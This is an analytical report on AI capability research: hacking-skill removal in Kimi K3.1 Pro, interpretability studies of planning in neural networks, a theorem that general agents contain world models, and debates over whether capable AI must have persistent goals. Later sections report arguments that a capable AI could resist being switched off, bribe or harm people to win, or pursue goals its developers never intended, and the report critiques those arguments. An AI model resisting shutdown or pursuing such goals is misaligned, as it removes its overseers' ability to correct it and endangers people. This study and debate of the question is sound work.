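The general factor can still be useful despite this objection. If a developer could improve hundreds of skills by training a bigger model on the same mixture of text, a customer would care little whether the skills shared a mechanism. But it would matter for a skill that the text didn't cover. In the deep world, the bigger model should improve at that skill too, while in the contingent world someone would have to collect the right data first.

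Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Robot control once looked like a good test. Performance on it follows coding skill fairly closely, but if companies now train models for it, the leading models' scores are only weak evidence of transfer.

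The choice of benchmarks also matters. *General capability*, a forum essay, points out that benchmarks depend partly on the models they measure, because test designers tend to choose tasks that current models can partly do, and developers then work to improve their scores on them. A related proposal, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, uses four measures of skill instead of one because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, would score very poorly on such an index.

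The evidence therefore suggests that a general factor summarises the performance of today's language models well, but it does not establish that they have one general ability. An experiment that changed a model's training in one subject and measured the effect on its skills would be more informative.

### Can developers remove a single skill?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran an experiment of this kind before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Anyone can download the model, and it can't be recalled afterwards, so Moonshot wanted to limit its usefulness for cyberattacks. Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens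 whatever worked. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

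The version with the security material gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the released model gained 47.7. So about 83% of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed the material meant to produce it. Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But most of the new hacking ability apparently came from other training, probably because exploiting a flaw uses many of the same skills as fixing one, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it crashes.

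This doesn't mean that hacking ability comes with general intelligence of any kind. Programming and hacking are closely related, and Moonshot AI didn't test whether training on history or poetry would have had the same effect. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, and reports gains in all of them. We would expect this in either of Epoch AI's two worlds.

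The released model also started with some knowledge of security, because it was built on K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. The extra training may therefore have taught it to use what it had learned earlier. Some security material may also have remained after the cuts, for instance in ordinary discussions of programming errors. A cleaner experiment would exclude the material throughout training. Moonshot found security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with Maier's statement that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack.

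Kimi K3 shows that a model can be strong in general and still lag at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, jointly evaluated its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than the Chinese model GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. It also couldn't complete the hardest levels of a test built on 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. One hypothesis is that K3 lagged because its training data lacked material on cyberattacks.

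If that is right, leaving out the material held K3 back at first, but further training in general programming made up much of the difference. A developer who wanted to keep a future model from hacking at all might then have to make it worse at programming too.

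## Do capable AI models run on many heuristics or on planning?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine could behave intelligently without any internal representation of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, summarise his view as the claim that the world is its own best model. An agent that keeps sensing the world and reacting to it doesn't need to store a copy of it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it bumps into something can cover most of a room without a map or a plan.

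If Brooks was right, AI systems might become very capable just by accumulating heuristics. The alternative is planning, in which a system predicts the results of several possible actions and uses those predictions to choose one. This requires a world model, the internal representation that the system uses to make the predictions. We can't tell from test scores which method a system uses. A chess program might find a winning move by working through the opponent's replies, or because that kind of move usually won in similar positions during training. Researchers therefore look inside the network.

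### How to find a plan inside a network

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. To look for a plan, researchers record the activations on many examples and train a simple program, called a probe, to use them to predict what the network will do several steps later. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about what the network will do later.

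However, the network may not use that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output far in advance, even though counting in twos doesn't require planning.

Researchers therefore also alter the activations. They might run the network on a second problem, copy some of the activations from that run into the original run, and see whether the network now does what it did on the second problem. If it does, the copied activations were guiding its behaviour.

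### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. The researchers found no single procedure that works on numbers of any length, like the column-by-column subtraction children learn. In the smaller of the two Llama 3 models they tested, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the model's performance on each operation, and most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range.

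Enough rules of this kind can pick out one number even though none of them calculates it. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours those from 140 to 165, and a third favours those that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to types of heuristic they had defined. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on questions that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other questions fell less. In another model, Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to the question reduced accuracy almost to zero. This happened at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics had not replaced an earlier method.

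This is strong evidence that a useful skill can consist of many memorised rules. But the skill was limited, since the Llama questions involved one operation on numbers up to 1,000, and the model still made mistakes. These models also process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to work column by column. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that process each digit separately might work differently. A model that writes out its working might also follow a general procedure from line to line while using heuristics to produce each line.

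### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts something very accurately has also learned the laws behind it. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1).

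The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on examples of the correct forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its new predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. According to one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance made no difference. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

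The researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves usually suggested legal moves. When they further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network seemed to have kept enough information to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest.

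The orbit network may have failed because nothing in its original task required it to work out forces. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very accurately by describing them as ellipses. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to Vafa and colleagues in *From Kepler to Newton* by changing how a transformer learned the same kind of task. The original network had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

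To get from Kepler to Newton, they let the network see only the most recent positions. If Δt is a short time between observations, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is its position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to get the acceleration right, which amounts to working out the force. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse instead. With the shorter view, Liu and colleagues found representations of Newtonian forces inside the network.

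Transformers can learn the law of gravity, but a nearly perfect score at predicting orbits doesn't guarantee that they have. This matters when someone wants to use a network for a task that differs from its training, because heuristics that work very well on the original task may be useless for the new one.

### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Chess engines usually plan because programmers wrote a search procedure for them. Leela Chess Zero has one too, but its neural network can also suggest a move by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without the search, focusing on positions that are hard to solve without considering later moves. Where Leela found a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

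The network also used this information. Altering the activations for squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on which move it chose. Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves back to the squares of earlier ones, as we would expect if later moves helped to determine the current one.

The 92% figure doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead, because the researchers selected positions where it was likely to. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, but that this depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that patterns learned in training can override its look-ahead.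 One network can therefore contain both heuristics and planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning in an agent that was built without a world model or search procedure. The agent learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck. They used probes to find plans in the agent's activations, and altering those plans changed what it did. The plans appeared during training when the agent began to benefit from extra computation before it moved. Its method resembled a search that works forward from the starting position and backward from the goal, exploring several routes at once.

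This agent is close to being an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since it seems to search internally for a plan that solves the puzzle. It is good evidence that planning can emerge without anyone designing it, at least when a task strongly rewards planning. But the experiment gives no reason to think the agent had any aim beyond solving the puzzle.

### Do language models choose a rhyme in advance?

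In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In an example that Hanna and Ameisen describe, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The Anthropic researchers found activations that represented "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. When they altered these activations, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

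The change in the earlier words matters because a model can rhyme without planning. It could write most of the second line and only then pick a final word that rhymes with the first line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore say that a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text before it.

They applied this test to five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" rather than "a". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the activations that represented the coming noun,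 "an" became less likely. When they multiplied those activations by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became more likely. So the larger models planned, but only about a word ahead.

The largest model completed couplets with a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but it mostly retrieved the rhyme sound late in the second line. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the representation of the sound at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did. They found some signs of planning for short phrases such as "in the night", but little evidence of it for whole lines.

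Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright". Only Gemma-3-27B clearly responded, following the new rhyme in 63% of its attempts at the most effective layer. The other models still relied on the last word of the first line, even though several of them also had the rhyme stored at the line break, so using probes alone would have greatly overestimated how much the models planned.

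The 63% comes from only five pairs of lines, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. The experiment also doesn't test whether Gemma chose its earlier words to prepare for the rhyme. Gemma may only have moved information about the sound to a position where it was easier to use.

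These studies suggest that language models learn to plan task by task, and that short-range planning comes first. The models studied were much smaller than the strongest current models, so the results are a poor guide to how far ahead the strongest models plan. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that the training method affects planning. When a model is trained to predict existing text, it is always given the correct earlier words, even where its own predictions would have been bad. In reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own output, so planning may help it more.

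### What an agent with long-range goals must contain

The experiments so far describe particular networks. Richens and colleagues instead proved a theorem about any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, whatever its design. The theorem applies to a simplified world:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions to choose from.
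- The probabilities that govern what happens next never change.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

A goal in this world can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen, then the living room, then the charging station. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

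Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, then an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of this probability just from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. For goals of depth 10, the limit on the error is

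√(0.5 / (9 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.25

so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, which isn't very informative. For goals of depth 100, the limit is

√(0.5 / (99 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.07

and the agent's choices must reflect the true probability quite closely. Long goals make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 can fail far more often than the best possible agent, but if it meets even that standard at depth 1,000, the error is again at most about 0.07.

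The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a button might open a door 30% of the time. The agent can aim for either "the door opens at most r times in ten presses" or "the door opens more than r times". When r is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 2". When r is 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it switches to "at most 3". An observer who sees where the agent switches can infer that the button opens the door about 30% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

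Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

### Why looking one step ahead isn't enough

The formula gives no limit when n = 1, because it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues proved separately that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, even if it always makes the best choice.

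Suppose one button opens a door 60% of the time and another does so 30% of the time. An agent that wants the door open now should press the first button, and should do the same if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. It only needs to know which button works more often, so its choices can't reveal the exact probabilities. Those matter only for goals that span several presses, such as getting the door to open more than three times in ten.

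The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the results on arithmetic. A model that answers a subtraction problem in one step can rely on heuristics, while a robot that must complete a hundred sub-goals in different orders needs much more information about the consequences of its actions.

### Agents that gamble or can't see everything

Real agents sometimes choose at random, and they rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both situations. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between two incompatible goals would do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the world. The limit on the error is also looser. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a randomising agent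 needs goals of depth 201 to guarantee an error of at most about 0.08, slightly worse than the original theorem guarantees at depth 100.

Cifuentes also showed that agents need less generality than the original theorem assumed. For agents that don't randomise, handling choices between two sequences of sub-goals is enough, and the error then shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n rather than 1/√n.

The result for agents that cannot fully observe their world depends on defining goals by the world's true state. This is odd, because an agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals were defined only by what the agent can observe, the theorem could fail. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, an agent could do as well as possible without learning anything about how the states change.

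Real agents are also much better at some things than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore gives a separate guarantee for each transition between states, based on how well the agent performs on goals involving that transition. An agent could then have an accurate model of the parts of the world it handles well and a poor model of the rest.

### A world model without a plan

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is a serious problem for Brooks's view if he means that a general agent can avoid learning how the world works. But their theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain information about how the world works. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

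In principle, an agent could use a table listing the right action for every situation and goal. An observer could extract a world model from the table, even though the agent only looked up actions. In practice, the table would be impossibly large, because the number of possible goals grows very quickly with their depth. A working agent has to store the information more compactly. A world model that it uses for planning is an obvious candidate, but the theorem doesn't rule out a very large set of heuristics.

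Part of the difficulty is that people use "world model" to mean different things, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Richens and colleagues mean accurate predictions of what happens next. By that standard, Vafa and colleagues' network had an excellent model of planetary orbits, although it had not learned the law of gravity.

The theorem doesn't support the separate argument that hard tasks require an AI to want something, because an agent can meet all the theorem's conditions while dropping each goal as soon as someone supplies another. The theorem treats an agent as a rule that takes in a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. In this report's terms, these are supplied goals. The proof depends on being able to give the agent one goal after another and compare its choices. An agent that ignored these requests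 to pursue a persistent goal of its own would not meet the theorem's standard of competence. An agent with a persistent goal could still meet the standard by doing what people asked, so the theorem doesn't rule such goals out.

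## Does solving new and long problems require having goals?

Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle whether an AI that can solve very hard problems must also have goals. Several AI safety researchers argue that it must, based on the kind of thinking that new problems require, the obstacles that arise in long tasks, and the consistent preferences that a rational agent supposedly has. These arguments give some support to the idea that capable systems will steer towards outcomes, but much less to the idea that they will have goals that persist after they receive a new instruction.

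### Is general reasoning all-or-nothing?

Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that goals come with it. The argument has four steps:

1. To solve any new kind of problem, a system must be able to form new concepts and plan with them straight away.
2. A system either has this ability or doesn't, with nothing in between.
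3. Each step of such reasoning is a step towards some outcome, so it needs an objective.
4. A generally intelligent system is therefore goal-directed.

Ruthenis illustrates the ability with tic-tac-toe. Someone who has forgotten the game but reads the rules and has an hour to think will probably easily beat a machine that moves at random, because they can work out from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable. A language model that reads "vulpnftj = −1" can also work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, although it has probably never seen that word. But Ruthenis thinks the model is only filling in the blank for a variable's name in a procedure it has already learned. On this view, language models do everything this way, though some of their procedures are very abstract.

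The second premise relies on an analogy with computers. A computer is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can run every program that any other computer can run. A machine that falls slightly short of this can't run some of those programs, however fast it is. Ruthenis expects general intelligence to have a similar threshold, above which a system could come to understand anything.

However, the threshold for computers is extremely low. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay gives the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules define the whole system. Given a long enough row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but it is impractical for everyday tasks such as accounting. Ordinary computers passed the threshold decades ago, and have become more useful since then because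 of better programs, more memory and greater speed. If minds are similar, many animals and AI systems may already be past the threshold without being especially clever.

Ruthenis replies that Turing-completeness is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient, because a general mind also needs a way to plan with concepts it has just formed. In Ruthenis's example, an animal has to taste a new fruit to learn whether it is good, while a person can learn this from a description. The commenter answers that animals also learn by watching others, and that language and culture could explain the rest of the difference. This disagreement also makes it hard to say why humans became dominant, and an analogy with computers can't resolve it.

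Another commenter suggests a geometric series as a better model. We might suppose that each useful idea leads, on average, to r further ideas, each of which leads to r more. One idea then eventually produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 if r is 0.5, 5 if r is 0.8 and 10 if r is 0.9, but it grows without limit once r reaches 1. So there could be a real threshold even if systems below it differed enormously in ability. In that case, the second premise, that there is nothing in between, would be wrong.

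Evidence since 2023 also casts doubt on the second premise. Ruthenis wrote that a system below the threshold would not contribute new research results, and cited language models' lack of scientific breakthroughs as a sign that they were below it. But OpenAI has since published hundreds of results on open mathematical problems. Either the model that produced them is above the threshold, or a system below it can do original research. Ruthenis allows that a system might be weak for a while after crossing the threshold, and that outsiders might not notice. This makes the claim easier to reconcile with the new results, but also much harder to test.

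### An objective for every step

The third premise is more plausible, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. Someone thinking about a chess position needs to know whether they are trying to win, lose to a child, or compose a puzzle. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to a function in a computer program that requires an objective as an input.

A satellite navigation system similarly needs a destination, but the user can choose any destination. Ruthenis denies that a general mind must have a fixed goal, since it could apply the same reasoning to any goal. The argument therefore shows at most that general reasoning needs to be given a goal.

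Nobody can supply every objective for a hard problem in advance, so an AI may have to set some of them itself. A mathematician who wants to prove a theorem may decide to prove a smaller result first, then abandon it when it turns out to be useless. An AI that does the same chooses the smaller objective to serve the one the user gave it, and has no reason to keep pursuing it after the user moves on to something else.

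To conclude that the system has a persistent goal, we also have to assume that something in it chooses objectives for its own reasons. Ruthenis expects training to leave an AI with desires that do this, and expects the AI to reflect on them and reach conclusions nobody can predict. That may be true, but it is a claim about what training produces and doesn't follow from the nature of reasoning.

### Staying on target in a long task

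The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes an argument that doesn't require general intelligence to be all-or-nothing. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks in the real world meet obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system can complete such tasks reliably only if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same target.
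3. To keep finding new ways to reach a target is to want it "in the behaviorist sense".
4. A system that reliably completes long tasks therefore wants something in this sense.

Soares talks about the system's goals without claiming that it has feelings. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

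A simple calculation shows why staying on target matters so much. Suppose that a task has 50 obstacles, and that a system gets past each one 95% of the time but otherwise gives up or wanders off. Its chance of finishing is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. To finish 95% of the time, it would have to get past each obstacle about 99.9% of the time.

Soares had also argued that nobody can write out a complete plan for such a task. If a biologist expects to run 20 experiments, each with three possible results, a plan that covered every sequence of results would have 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. The biologist instead has to look at each result and think about what to do next, and an AI that replaced the biologist would have to do the same.

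The conclusion follows easily, because wanting something in the behaviorist sense just means being goal-directed. Soares calls the connection almost a tautology. He also makes two claims that are not true by definition. One is that the system may want something other than what its developers intended, just as evolution favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who invented contraception. The other is that a system very good at overcoming obstacles will treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

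The second of these doesn't follow from reliability. As a commenter observed, a system that succeeds with probability p can fail to overcome some obstacles, as long as their combined probability is at most 1 − p. If people switch off one run in a thousand, a system that always lets them do so can still finish 99.9% of its tasks. It can be extremely persistent in general and still let its users switch it off.

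A critical review that a reader later posted under Soares's essay makes the related point that people can want both to finish a project and to behave with integrity, and that the second desire can win when the two conflict. An AI might be similar, though being able to describe such an AI doesn't mean we can train one.

### Finding a way to any stated outcome

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a system may be very good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. We could test this by asking the same question about Y. If the system is just as helpful with Y, it apparently has a general skill at finding ways to reach outcomes and no attachment to X. Such a system could also work on the biologist's problem, because a user could ask it for the next step after each experiment. It would respond to every surprise without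 needing to carry a goal of its own from one question to the next.

Christiano thought that Soares's argument used "want" in two senses. In the first, an AI wants whatever its prompt mentions, but only in the sense that it proposes good ways to get it, so people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. In the second, an AI has wants that people can't control or test, and arguments that AI will resist its developers depend on this sense. Soares's premises support the first sense, but his warning about switching the system off requires the second.

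Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, responded that wanting comes in degrees. He thought the language models of 2023 already wanted things if they had suitable prompts and training, particularly when a program called them repeatedly. He expected future systems to want things to a greater degree. Christiano's position also puzzled him, because Christiano thought AI systems were likely to end up wanting reward, which seemed to Kokotajlo an even stronger claim than Soares's.

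Kokotajlo is right that a model in such a loop can steer towards an outcome, and models can now complete far longer tasks than they could in 2023. But a system can pursue a goal well without keeping it for long. A good builder may overcome every problem with one house, then move on to the next without caring what happens to the first. Christiano can also, without contradiction, expect a particular kind of training to produce a lasting desire for reward while denying that long tasks require one.

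Long tasks make the distinction between supplied and persistent goals somewhat less clear, however. An AI that spends a month organising a conference will read thousands of emails and web pages, and some of them may contain instructions. If it obeyed them all, it would never finish. It has to keep its goal despite most new instructions but give it up when the right person asks. A developer could get this balance wrong, and a system that kept its goals when it should give them up might still perform very well on most tasks.

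### Chess engines and fusion plants

Soares accepts that a chess engine wants to win in a limited sense, because it can reach checkmate however its opponent replies. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the engine does nothing to stop someone who flips over the board or refuses to move its pieces. If we count the engine as wanting to win, knowing that a system wants something in this sense does very little to help us predict its behaviour in the real world. If we don't, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

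This is a good objection to the idea that skill at planning brings broad ambitions, but a weaker one to Soares's argument about long tasks, because chess has no unforeseen obstacles. The rules define every legal move, and the engine considers only those. A person who had to win a chess game by any means might secretly consult Stockfish or bribe the opponent. An AI running a company would also have many possible actions, including some that affect people who get in its way. A goal may therefore become more dangerous when a system can consider more kinds of action, even if the goal itself is no stronger.

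Another participant imagined an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions and answers questions. It might provide a design for a fusion power plant, explain how to obtain the raw materials, and describe how to manage the project, while people did the building. The oracle would do much of the thinking for a very long task without directing anything itself. It also couldn't influence its own training data, so there would be no obvious reason for training to make it want to influence the world.

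Someone else replied that the oracle might have to think much like an agent. To design a plant that worked, it would need to anticipate problems and revise the design. It might even have to do this better than an agent, because it couldn't watch the construction and adapt. It might work through the whole project in an internal simulation. Whether the system appeared to want anything would then depend on how people had connected it to the world, not on how it thought.

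Solving new and long problems does seem to require planning, but the planning can stop once the answer is ready. One commenter noted that optimisation can be a useful subroutine without being the top-level process that controls everything. For example, a person can spend a day solving a friend's puzzle without devoting their life to puzzles.

A defender of Soares answered that someone who solves a friend's puzzle does so because of other goals, such as enjoying the friendship, and that an AI able to answer many hard questions would probably have further goals too. The comparison with people is weak evidence for this, because people have needs and desires from birth, long before they can answer hard questions, and we would expect these to motivate their later thinking. An AI system can learn to answer questions without ever being hungry or lonely.

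### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed many of the same issues in a long written conversation in September 2021. Ngo suggested that an AI could become much better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world. He cited GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which could do a variety of reasoning tasks but didn't act much like an agent.

Yudkowsky responded that people underestimate how much solving hard intellectual problems has in common with achieving things in the world. He compared this to driving red cars and blue cars. The two skills are nearly identical, so it would be hard to build a system that was very good at driving red cars but couldn't easily learn to drive blue ones. Our ancestors left more descendants if they could make stone handaxes and outwit one another, and the brains that resulted could also do nuclear engineering,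 even though they hadn't evolved for it.

Ngo draws a different lesson from evolution. He argues that it shaped human brains mainly to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. An AI that was as good at science as Einstein might therefore be much easier to build than one that was equally good at taking over the world. In comments on Raemon's essay *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), he added that humans came to dominate the planet without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An AI trained mainly on mathematics might be able to solve it before it could dominate the planet.

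Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed more than this suggests. Yudkowsky thought that someone could plausibly build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent. He was more worried about science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, choose experiments for what they will reveal, and explain the results to people. He also agreed with Ngo that ignorance can make abilities seem more closely linked than they are. If we knew nothing about how brains process sight and sound, we might assume that any creature that could see could also hear.

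The mathematical results of 2026 fit Ngo's expectation that AI could be extraordinarily good at mathematics before it could take over the world, but they don't show whether the models that produced them have goals. Yudkowsky suspected that nobody would reach AGI just by adding layers to a system like GPT-3, which he thought relied on an enormous number of shallow patterns. Today's models aren't a clean test of that suspicion, because developers now train them with a great deal of reinforcement learning as well as next-word prediction.

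Ngo also thought that developers might limit how long an AI could pursue a goal. If they trained it only on experiments that took a few hours or days, then after a week it might lose track of what it was doing. Yudkowsky doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens but could then use about 4,000. The tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo, so they differed mainly over how much further such an ability might extend.

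### A planner that never acts

Ngo then proposed a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan. The situation could be imaginary. Such a system would plan for consequences without trying to bring any of them about.

Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent idea and that the system might be somewhat safer than an agent. But someone could describe the real world to it and carry out the plan it produced, which might be as dangerous as anything an agent would do. He thought the danger came from "the work you're trying to do", however the system does it. A difficult goal in a complicated world may have solutions that harm people, and a powerful search could find them whether or not the system cared about the result.

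This is a substantial concession on whether capability requires persistent goals, because the hypothetical planner is very capable and pursues nothing beyond the problem in front of it. Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that training might not produce such a planner, even if developers trained it only on imaginary situations. Natural selection favoured people who had descendants, but it didn't make descendants the only thing people cared about. Training might similarly produce a planner with goals other than solving the problems its developers set.

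Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they claim that AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things. By "want" they mean reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. This is close to Soares's 2023 definition, so Christiano's objection still applies. We also need a reason to think that a new instruction wouldn't change which outcomes an AI steers towards.

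The computer scientist Lance Fortnow questions the book's starting point in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He accepts that a crafty AI determined to destroy humanity could succeed, but asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. By Dennett's standard, we should when this helps us predict what a system will do, but we can't infer what the system will want later from a good prediction about its current task.

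### Paying $3 to end up where you started

The remaining argument comes from the theory of rational choice. Suppose that someone owns a mug. They prefer a lamp to the mug, a clock to the lamp, and the mug to the clock, and they will pay $1 each time to swap what they have for something they prefer. A trader can offer them three swaps:

| Swap | Now owns | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mug | $0 |
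| Mug for lamp | Lamp | $1 |
| Lamp for clock | Clock | $2 |
| Clock for mug | Mug | $3 |

They now have the mug they started with and $3 less, even though they preferred each new item to the one they gave up. The trader can repeat the cycle until their money runs out. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. In a second conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that understanding his idea of utility would take exercises he didn't know how to prescribe. He suggested that one set might be working out, a few dozen times, how to take money from an agent with inconsistent choices.

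People have used money pumps to argue that advanced AI will have goals:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can end up worse off by its own standards when it could have avoided this.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI won't let that happen.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI will therefore maximise expected utility.
4. Anything that maximises expected utility is goal-directed.

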